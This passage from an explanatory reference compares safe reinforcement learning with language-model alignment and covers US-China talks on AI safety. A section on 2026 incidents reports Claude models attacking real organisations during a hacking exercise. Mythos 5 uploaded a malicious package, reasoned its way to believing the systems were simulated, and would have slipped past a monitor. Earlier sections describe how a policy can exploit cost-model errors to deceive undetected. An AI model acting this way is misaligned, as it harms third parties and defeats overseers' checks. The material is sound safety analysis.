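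The articles are at least four years old, and authors who publish openly may avoid the most sensitive failures. The articles are evidence that Chinese experts were discussing reliability, but they don't establish whether anyone acted on it. There is no known public audit of Chinese military AI comparable to GAO's, and no published count of Chinese projects without safety requirements, unfilled oversight jobs or officials unsure whether anyone is monitoring a system. The United States publishes such figures, which is partly why it looks worse on these measures.

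## Comparison with civilian alignment: which methods and findings carry over

Alignment researchers might borrow methods and findings from this research. They already train language models under limits on expected cost. Recent experiments with simulated vehicles support the finding that policies can come to depend on a safety filter, but this is still a hypothesis for language models. In 2026, AI companies began to adopt aviation-style safety cases, which are arguments that a machine is safe enough to use, but these companies have much less evidence than aircraft makers do.

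### Training a chatbot under a limit

Companies commonly turn a language model into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people judge usefulness and harm together, a dangerous answer can still score highly if it is useful enough, much as an aircraft's reward for a quick flight can outweigh its penalty for flying over a crowd.

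Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements. The team, at Peking University, worked in four steps:

1. Paid workers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt was "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer would win on helpfulness and a refusal on harmlessness.
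2. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings.
3. A cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. It gives harmful answers a positive number and harmless ones a negative number.
4. RL trained the language model to earn the highest average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. A Lagrange multiplier adjusted the price of harm during training.

This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) applied to answers instead of flights. Dai and colleagues first formulated a stricter rule, that every answer to every prompt must have a cost of zero or less. RL could not easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. Suppose the limit is zero and a model gives 95 harmless answers with a cost of −2 each and 5 very harmful ones with a cost of 10 each. The average cost is −1.4, so the model meets the limit.

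Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. From the second round on, they also attacked the model with hostile prompts and added the successful attacks to the training set. The share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also scored the final model higher than the original. On the usual scale, the scores imply that they would prefer its answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

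The team also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. Low and high penalties improved one quality but worsened the other, and the middle ones performed worse than the adjustable multiplier. Achiam and colleagues had the same trouble choosing a penalty for their four-legged robot, so this difficulty carried over from simulated robots. The test covered only single questions and answers, not conversations, and some of its prompts came from the same rounds of attack as the training prompts.

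### What later versions changed

Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished model meets its limit on average harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes this criticism and substitutes a limit that the model must meet with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, so researchers have not settled how to set the penalty for harm. It also notes that Safe RLHF, like most RLHF, keeps the trained model close to its starting version.

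Heavy computing requirements have driven other changes. Safe RLHF needs three trained networks, which take a lot of memory and computing, according to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025). One successor, SafeDPO, replaces the RL stage with supervised learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

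All these versions still need a measure of how harmful an answer is. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) tested a new algorithm on a model with 70 million parameters, a hundredth of Alpaca's size, and scored its answers with the Peking University group's reward and cost models. Dai and colleagues reported that their combined cost model correctly labelled 85.83% of answers as safe or unsafe and ranked 70.44% of pairs correctly. A better algorithm will meet the limit more exactly, but it can't correct a cost model that labels a harmful answer as safe.

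### Where the method came from

Safe RLHF closely resembles the spacecraft research, but its citations do not support the idea that it grew out of military-funded work. Dai and colleagues took the CMDP from a textbook by Eitan Altman and their objective from a 2017 paper on risk-constrained learning. They solved the problem with a Lagrangian version of PPO, which *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) credits to a 2019 study by Ray and colleagues at OpenAI. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which describes a later dataset, likewise names safe RL as the inspiration.

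The evidence shows only that the two fields share mathematics. Citations show where an idea came from but not who paid for it, and some of the earlier researchers may have had defence grants. Lagrange multipliers date from the eighteenth century. Civilian programmes and companies helped pay for Achiam's algorithm. Safe RLHF does not use shields, which military offices helped pay for.

### A docking limit and a rule against deception

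The docking spacecraft had to obey v² ≤ 2ax. A rangefinder measures the distance x, other instruments measure the closing speed v, and engineers can test the thrusters to find the braking deceleration a. Engineers who disagree about whether the craft is within the limit can measure again.

Now suppose the rule is "do not deceive the user". Nobody has agreed what to measure:

- **The truth of each sentence.** A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, and a false sentence in a short story deceives nobody.
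- **What the user believes afterwards.** No instrument reads this, and users can also reach false beliefs by their own mistakes.
- **What the model believes.** A rule could forbid statements that the model itself takes to be false. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, considered a similar rule for harmful advice and found that it would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network, which is hard to build.

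A designer therefore has to collect human judgements and train a cost model on them. Dai's workers agreed with one another on safety only 66.53% of the time. Unlike a distance in metres, a harmlessness score also changes meaning with the instructions workers receive. The guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, tell workers to give a bare refusal 0 for harmlessness, though many people would call it harmless, and to keep scores of 2 and 3 for detailed explanations.

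Unlike most other harms, a successful deception also fools the worker looking for it, who then labels the answer honest. The labels are therefore least accurate for successful deceptions, which are the ones that matter most.

A capable policy can exploit such errors. Suppose a language model can choose among 1,000 answers to a question. Of these, 900 are honest and earn 5 points of reward each, and 100 are deceptive and earn 8 each because they flatter the user. The cost model flags 95 of the deceptive answers and misses the other 5. A model that chose at random would give an undetected deceptive answer 0.5% of the time. A model that had learned to maximize reward at no measured cost would give one every time and still get a perfect safety score.

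The policy has to find those five answers first, and a weak policy may not. Keeping the policy close to its starting version makes rare answers harder to reach. But a cost model that is good enough for a weak policy may be useless for a strong one, even though the cost model's accuracy on a fixed test is the same.

Policies also exploit errors in simulated physics. The air-combat agents in DARPA's ACE programme overloaded their simulated aircraft because they could not break. Engineers could correct this because they knew how much load a real F-16 can bear. Someone who suspects that a deception score is wrong has no equivalent figure to check it against.

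### Guaranteed safe AI

Instead of learning what harm looks like from examples, designers could write it down and prove that the system avoids it. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure of.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
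- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can check.

The docking filter is a small example. Its equations of motion are the world model, v² ≤ 2ax is the specification, and the proof that the craft never leaves the safe set serves as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers already routinely produce guarantees of this kind for robots and drones. They want to extend the approach to AI systems powerful enough to endanger large numbers of people.

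One paper argues that testing alone will not be enough to make AI systems safe. OpenAI's GPT-4 went through months of evaluation, yet ChatGPT users got past its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

The paper grades specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. At level 1, a group of people judge the system by intuition. Safe RLHF is close to this level because its cost model imitates such a group. A handwritten rule about one tractable property, such as docking speed, is at level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that a rule against lying raises similar difficulties.

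The world model can be wrong too. If its chance of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy proven to obey its specification in the model will obey it in reality over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this minimum is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. An AI agent that works on a task for a day may take thousands of steps.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers verified that the software on the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of bugs in its own code. That proof did not cover the landing itself or a broken transistor, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, researchers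 simulated only 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, so nobody could simulate years of a virus's effects on a human body to see whether it is dangerous.

A commenter below the essay replied that Dickson had attacked a much bigger claim than the one proposed. Proving that a laboratory machine will not make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating a human body. This is a good reply, but it replaces "harm" with a list, so the guarantee no longer covers unlisted pathogens.

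Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objected that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, treats his criticism and Dickson's as the two most substantive. The original paper had already argued that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to check, but someone still has to check them, and high average accuracy is not enough. A model that predicts 99.9% of events correctly is useless for preventing collisions if all its mistakes occur just before them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, also warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy.

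*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) also raises an objection in principle. It proves that no fixed verifier can certify every system that obeys its rules, however much computing power it has, because some compliant cases are too complex. This matters less in practice because a cautious verifier can reject whatever it cannot certify, although it will then reject some safe systems. A docking filter already makes the same tradeoff when it leaves a margin.

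Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, has tried to put the idea into practice. Dalrymple designed its programme, which originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected and that the programme would concentrate on general tools for proving properties of software and hardware. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely by May 2026. By then the programme had moved £18 million from training specialised AI to those tools, and it now starts with cybersecurity.

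This programme has a documented military predecessor, DARPA's HACMS programme, which both Dalrymple and Ammann credit with showing that formally verified software can be made secure in practice. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was ARIA's incoming chief executive when Dalrymple spoke. But HACMS dealt with verifying software, not with machines that learn by trial and error, so it is better evidence that military funding has helped civilian assurance than that military RL has helped alignment. Ammann does list control barrier functions among the kinds of proof that the new tools should handle. She also expects that, as AI takes over proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

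### Do language models come to depend on filters?

Hamilton and colleagues found in 2022 that some spacecraft policies trained with a safety filter flew badly without one. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports a more extreme result in simulations where three vehicles had to reach their goals among four obstacles. Once the researchers removed the filter, policies trained with the SAC algorithm collided in 98.3% of runs, and those trained with another algorithm, IQL, collided in 8.0%. With 16 vehicles, policies trained with either algorithm collided in every run because the training data contained no crowded near-collisions.

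The paper attributes the 98.3% to "action aliasing". A filter can turn several unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so the policy has no reason to learn which proposals are safe. To fix this, the researchers trained the policy to imitate a controller with the filter on. Collisions without the filter fell to zero in the original setting and to between 2% and 13% with 16 vehicles. Giving more weight to the reward raised the rate at which vehicles reached their goals from 93.2% to 97.9%, but also caused more collisions in the crowded setting.

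The same thing could happen in a language model. Suppose a company runs a filter during RL that replaces every dangerous answer with a standard refusal worth 0 points. If the model writes the refusal itself, it also earns 0. Training then doesn't teach the model to stop drafting dangerous answers, and users will see them if the filter fails.

A researcher could test whether this happens by training two copies of a language model, one with a filter and one without, then removing the filter and counting the harmful answers from each. Dai and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their method penalizes harmful answers during training, which is closer to the penalty that worked best for Hamilton's spacecraft. They also recommend checks before and after the model answers. Action aliasing can't occur if a company adds such checks only after training, because the model never learned with them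 in place.

### Safety cases in aviation and at AI companies

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In aviation, it draws on hazard analyses like the one Hobbs and colleagues made for the planned formation flight. Analysts can also combine the failure rates of the parts in a diagram called a fault tree. If two sensors each fail independently on one flight in 1,000, both will fail on about one flight in a million.

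In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies have structured safety documents before continuing any RL training run on their most advanced models. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

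The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes several practical rules in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. The safety case must cover training, the isolation of the model from other systems, and monitoring. A colleague who did not help write the case then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team must respond. Any senior reviewer can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and if someone finds a new flaw that undermines the case, every affected run is supposed to pause. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also set out safeguards for later stages, when staff and then the public use a model.

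| Question | An aircraft system | A frontier training run |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong? | Analysts list hazards for a fixed design and a stated use | New abilities can bring hazards that nobody listed |
| How often? | Tests and service records give failure rates for many parts | Developers have few comparable rates for misaligned behaviour |
| Does the evidence concern the current version? | A significant design change needs new evidence | Training keeps changing the model |
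| Who can refuse? | A regulator outside the company | Senior staff inside the company |

The written dissent and the vetoes are useful, and neither requires a failure rate. But the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model, and without failure rates they can't tell whether the remaining risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. Khlaaf and West make a similar complaint that the AI industry has replaced older risk thresholds with vaguer terms. OpenAI, to its credit, does not claim that its documents meet the older standard.

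Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, sort models mainly by the catastrophic harm their abilities could make possible. Dalrymple and colleagues compare them to the levels in industrial standards such as the Pentagon's Military Standard 882, but the Pentagon's standard also accounts for the probability of harm, which Anthropic's levels mostly leave out.

### When Claude attacked real systems

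Four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 test the comparison with safety filters. They happened in exercises where a Claude model had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told in the prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected, and it entered real systems belonging to other organisations.

The intended limit was to attack only the machines in the exercise. Applying that limit requires knowing which machines those are, just as the docking filter requires knowing the distance to the target. The false statement about the internet corrupted that information, as a faulty rangefinder would corrupt the distance. The limit was also partly missing, because no prompt specified which systems were in bounds.

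Anthropic's first explanation, in July, fitted this picture well: Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because its instructions described everything as simulated. By September the company had concluded that this explanation was too generous. It examined three of the incidents in depth and found a different failure in each.

The case most like a plain sensor failure involved an internal research model. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica, and stopped its attack when it realised its mistake. Even then, it may have stopped partly by luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same record.

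Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that it was allowed to attack because the exercise network could reach the company and the company's name matched the fictional target's. The model understood the machines correctly but was wrong about its permission to attack them, which no instrument measures. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

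Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic edited the record to make that less plausible, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the preceding work, were much more likely to think it came from a real system.

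Mythos 5's false picture was therefore partly its own doing. Schedule pressure does not make a spacecraft's rangefinder read high, but this model tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it finish the task. Safety filters usually assume accurate sensors, but the usual assumptions don't account for a policy that reasons its way to a convenient interpretation of the readings.

The same reasoning could also defeat a safeguard. One of Anthropic's monitors looks for dangerous behaviour by reading the model's reasoning afterwards, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Suppose a model makes this mistake in one run in 1,000, and the monitor misses one bad run in 100. A fault tree that treats these failures as independent gives a rate of one undetected attack in 100,000 runs. If the argument that misleads the model always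 misleads the monitor too, the true rate is one in 1,000.

Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions as they happen, did better, reliably catching the behaviour when Anthropic tested them on the incidents. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Unlike a rule against deception, a rule against internet access covers something a computer can record, namely whether any data leaves the test network. The isolation failed because someone had set it up wrongly, much as an engineer might leave a safety filter switched off.

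### How much of alignment this research addresses

The best argument that military-funded safety research helps alignment is that AI systems now take actions that a filter can check. A chatbot only produces text, but an agent also spends money, deletes files and sends data. A company could forbid an agent to spend more than £500, delete anything outside one folder or contact any machine outside its network. A computer can check an action against these limits before it takes effect, so a filter can enforce them without any information about the agent's beliefs. Mythos 5 needed an outside connection, an email account and an upload to do its damage, and blocking any one of them would have stopped it.

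Aircraft and spacecraft engineers have spent years learning how such filters fail. Two limits can conflict, a backup can act too late, and a policy can look safe only because a filter is correcting it. Engineers can also train hundreds of policies to compare ways of using a filter, as Hamilton and colleagues did, but nobody could afford to do this with the largest language models.

The best counterargument is that all this research begins after someone has decided what to forbid. Alignment also covers intentions that nobody has written down. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the gap between what designers specify and what they intend a central reason to worry about advanced AI. They add that a system may fail to adopt even a correctly specified goal. The agent in the example could keep within its three limits and still send its owner a misleading report about how it spent the £500. A better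 spending filter would not prevent this, and a cost model trained to detect misleading reports would have the weaknesses described above.

The disagreement is over how much of the harm from advanced AI will come through actions that a computer can check in time. The 2026 break-ins involved such actions, so the engineering has more to offer now than when language models could only produce text. Bad advice, flattery and deception mostly can't be checked this way. Even actions that a computer can check may be harmless individually but dangerous together. An agent limited to £500 per payment could still make a hundred payments, a gap like the one in the XQ-58A drone's command limiters.

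## Diplomatic record: dual-use safety research and talks between rivals

The same kind of filter can enforce an AI agent's spending limit or a drone's speed limit, so publishing a better filter may also help a rival's armed forces. Governments that want to cooperate on AI safety have to decide what they can tell each other without improving each other's weapons. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold official talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they published little about how either arrangement would work.

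### Fewer crashes per flight, more flights

Suppose an army is testing a patrol drone that crashes on 5% of its flights. Commanders will not accept more than 1%, so the army keeps only 20 trial drones, flies each ten times a year, and can expect 10 crashes. Engineers then add a safety filter that cuts the crash rate to 0.5%. The army buys 1,000 drones, flies each ten times a year, and can now expect 50 crashes.

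Each flight is ten times less likely to end in a crash, but the army makes 10,000 flights a year instead of 200, so there are five times as many crashes. If the drones are armed, there are also 50 times as many armed flights, and the filter does nothing for the people they attack. This is the dual-use problem with safety research. A method that makes a drone less likely to crash also removes a reason not to use it. Obedience has the same effect, because a commander is more willing to send a drone near a defended border if it reliably turns back when ordered.

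Armed forces expect safety work to have this effect, and the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI presented it as a benefit.

The usual reply is that unreliable weapons are worse. If the army would have bought 1,000 drones anyway, the filter would have cut crashes from 500 a year to 50. Some crashes could also do harm far beyond the site. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that a distrustful government could mistake a technical failure for an attack and retaliate.

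Both arguments can be right, because the number of accidents is the number of flights multiplied by the crash rate. A filter that cuts the crash rate tenfold reduces accidents unless it causes flights to increase at least tenfold. The size of that increase depends on how much unreliability was holding the army back. In peacetime, commanders can wait for a better drone, so a safety improvement may lead to many more flights. In a war or an arms race, they may use whatever they have, and then the improvement mostly prevents accidents. Chinese military writers gave poor reliability as a reason for caution, but Kania feared that China's forces would field untested weapons in a hurry to catch up. The public evidence doesn't show whether caution or haste would prevail.

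A filter that reduces accidents may also increase deliberate attacks, and whether that is good or bad depends on the war. An engineer can't settle that question by measuring the crash rate.

Another reply is that some safety knowledge gives a rival little advantage. The braking rule for the docking spacecraft is school physics, and the theory of control barrier functions has been in open journals for years. Knowing that a policy may fly badly once its filter is removed does not extend a missile's range. But some research that its authors call safety research is plainly military. Fu and Yang's drone, for example, was "safe" when the enemy had not detected it, and no government would knowingly help a rival's drones avoid detection.

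### What a rival could safely be told

Whether rivals can safely cooperate on AI safety research depends on the method being studied. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked how far joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They concluded that shared protocols and research on verification (ways to check that someone is keeping an agreement) may be suitable areas for cooperation. The table applies their three criteria to a filter, a test procedure and an incident report.

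| What a state shares | Could it improve a rival's weapons? | Could it expose secrets? | Could someone misuse the exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published mathematics of a safety filter | Hardly, since the rival can already read it | No | Hardly |
| The working filter from a fighter aircraft | Yes | Yes, including the aircraft's physical limits | Yes, by provoking the filter or hiding malicious code in it |
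| A test procedure without results | Somewhat, because better tests can speed approval | A little, because it shows what the tests leave out | Yes, by tuning a weapon to pass |
| An incident report | Hardly | Yes, it may reveal a weakness | Yes, by passing off an attack as an accident |

The filter shows why "safety research" is too broad a category for these decisions. The docking rule, v² ≤ 2ax, contains the craft's maximum braking, a, so anyone with the working filter can find out how hard the craft can brake. A fighter's filter would contain similar figures and would also show when the aircraft gives way. An enemy who knew that the aircraft always turned aside at a certain distance could fly towards it to push it off course.

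Sharing a test procedure reveals less, provided the results are kept secret. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, suggests that the two countries exchange their testing principles and the way they document tests, but not code. He makes the proposal in a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue. One useful principle would be to test a policy with its filter off as well as on. A state could explain this without disclosing how its own aircraft performed. The dual-use problem would remain, because the explanation would help a rival approve good weapons sooner as well as reject bad ones.

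Incident reports carry the opposite risk. A rival learns little from them about building weapons but may learn how to defeat one. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, made this point while arguing for talks in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). She said that dialogue would let Washington see China's successes and failures. Without it, she asked, how could Americans understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it?" Her argument also gives Beijing a reason to disclose little.

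Verification may be a good subject for joint research, but it is hard to carry out on weapons. Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem" in which software with military uses sits in both civilian and military networks, and an observer can't easily tell a military drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. An inspector can count missiles from photographs, but checking a promise about a drone's neural network might require access to the drone's software, which could expose its weaknesses. Kahl concludes that verifiable agreements will be difficult and recommends beginning with measures that neither side would regret if the other cheated.

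A comparison of American and Chinese documents gives some grounds for optimism. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) coded 44 policy and company documents line by line. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy, and listed system reliability among the promising topics. However, the documents date from April 2024 or earlier and include the Biden executive order that Trump later withdrew. Many also come from companies that make chatbots, and two governments that agree chatbots should be reliable may still refuse to discuss the failure rates of their missiles.

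### Limits on contact between scientists

Sharing also requires people who are allowed to meet. All of the Seven Sons are on the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American goods, software or technology without a licence. American export rules generally exempt published research, so an engineer in Ohio may read and cite a Beihang paper on safety filters, but sending Beihang an unpublished design for an aircraft controller could be an offence.

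Other restrictions apply to people. In 2020 a US presidential proclamation denied entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations supporting "military-civil fusion", China's policy of combining civilian and military development. Britain requires researchers from many countries to get clearance before studying sensitive technical subjects at its universities, and universities add their own checks.

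These rules serve a purpose, because many Seven Sons graduates go to work for defence contractors. But basing them on affiliation also stops conversations that would help both sides. Engineers at military laboratories and defence universities know a lot about how filters fail on moving aircraft, and they are among the people least able to discuss it with their counterparts.

Xiao reports that opportunities for direct contact between Chinese and American researchers have become "increasingly limited". She wants meetings online or in third countries, where scientists can disagree openly without fearing that attendance will make later travel harder. She also describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments have the power to act in a crisis. If scientists can't meet, officials will have to negotiate about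 tests and failures they may not understand well.

Her account comes from long experience, but she helps run such meetings and gives no figures for their decline. She also makes a political complaint in her reply to Sisson, writing that China regards export controls and the Entity List as attempts to contain its AI development. American officials could answer that the armed forces' use of civilian research made the controls necessary. Each side's restrictions give the other a reason to impose more. Around the leaders' meeting in November 2026, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the relationship.

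Some researchers fear that military AI will also bring controls on research at home. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the leading AI conference NeurIPS, argues that AI-powered weapons threaten the openness of AI research. It calls for researchers to help write rules that define such weapons by how they behave. For example, if a government decided that a safety filter was a weapons component, a university might have to stop publishing work that car makers and hospitals also use. This is a forecast, and most of the papers on filters described in this reference are still freely available.

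### Two glossaries

Experts who do meet have spent much of their time on terminology. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's CISS have held unofficial expert talks, known as a Track II dialogue, on AI in national security. They had met 14 times by June 2026. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says that two private foundations paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries.

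The teams decided to write two parallel glossaries instead of seeking wording that both could accept. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024, they discussed their first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Each team set out the definitions published by its own government's agencies, and they compared the two. This format keeps differences visible that a shared definition might have hidden by being vague enough for each side to read in its own way.

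American and Chinese definitions of autonomous weapons differ widely. The American glossary, first published by Brookings (2024), uses the definition in Directive 3000.09, under which a weapon that picks its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. The Chinese government took a much narrower view in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, describing a lethal weapon that has no human control during its whole task, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills regardless of the target, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

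A drone that picks its own targets but obeys a recall order is an autonomous weapon under the American definition but not the Chinese one. China could therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons as it defines them and keep building that drone. An American negotiator who had not compared the definitions might think China had given up far more than it had.

The teams later turned to terms about risk. In Munich in February 2025 they proposed 20 terms and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American glossary gained nine terms that March and another in January 2026. It now covers escalation, strategic stability and dual-use technology as well as types of weapon.

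The glossary has no entry for "safety". The word appears in the entry for "reliable", which copies the Pentagon's 2020 principle and includes safety in reliability without defining it. This gap is awkward in a project about preventing misunderstandings, especially because *anquan* is ambiguous.

"Control" gets much more attention. In the entry on command, it means a commander's direction of forces. "Meaningful human control" requires informed decisions by operators, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. Three newer entries concern control of AI itself. They give different results for a drone that loses its radio link and flies home as programmed:

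| Term | Meaning in the American glossary | The drone that has lost its link |
|---|---|---|
| AI controllability | People can understand, regulate and manage its decisions and output | Nobody can manage it until the link returns |
| AI governability | It does its intended job, and people can detect unintended effects and switch it off | It does its job, but nobody can switch it off |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee the system | This counts as a loss of control |

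Many people would call this drone well behaved, because its designers wanted it to fly home. The glossary's definition was probably meant for something worse, since it mentions deception and self-replication as causes of lost control. But if an agreement used this definition and required each country to report every "loss of control", countries would have to report ordinary radio failures.

The entry for "catastrophic risk" has a similar problem. It defines the threshold as permanent harm to at least 20% of a nation's population, or the immediate loss of half its infrastructure or livable environment. By the first test, an accident would have to permanently harm about 68 million people in the United States but about 280 million in China. An accident that permanently harmed 100 million people could therefore count as catastrophic in the United States but not in China.

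Brookings presents these definitions as provisional and unofficial, and neither government has to use them. They are good evidence that experts can compare terms in detail during years of political hostility, but weaker evidence of what officials mean by those terms.

### The official record, 2024 to 2026

Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached the same understanding before the Geneva meeting. Their work may have made the statement easier to agree on, although neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles.

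The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information that decision relies on. Suppose an AI warning system reports 100 incoming missiles that do not exist, and a president has ten minutes to respond. A human would make the decision, as the statement requires, but the false report would largely have determined it. Qi Haotian of Peking University makes a related point in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from CISS. He writes that AI enters strategic decisions at many points, so the problem is larger than who controls the launch.

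After Geneva, the two governments held no official AI dialogue for two years. At a summit in Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start one. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the Chinese announcement gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, and might begin within four to eight weeks. Few details had emerged by July.

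By September, AI had become part of the trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language. Xi then visited Washington, and the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, as well as a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which differ slightly. The Americans called the subject "Super Intelligence", or SI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese called it AI and promised the exchange "in November". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the Trump administration now uses it for AI in general. A channel for "SI incidents" should therefore cover a drone with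 a small neural network, though someone who knew only the researchers' meaning would assume it did not.

The Chinese account also affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the September arrangements have no enforcement or verification and do not restrain either country's AI. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals less opaque to each other, rather than arms control. These limits are not defects in a confidence-building measure, but the arrangements still have to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November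 2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry for the date, and spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a Chinese news item. On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share testing methods. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, so either government could say that an exchange occurred. As of early December, there was no clear public report of a separate session at which officials or engineers compared tests.

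### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

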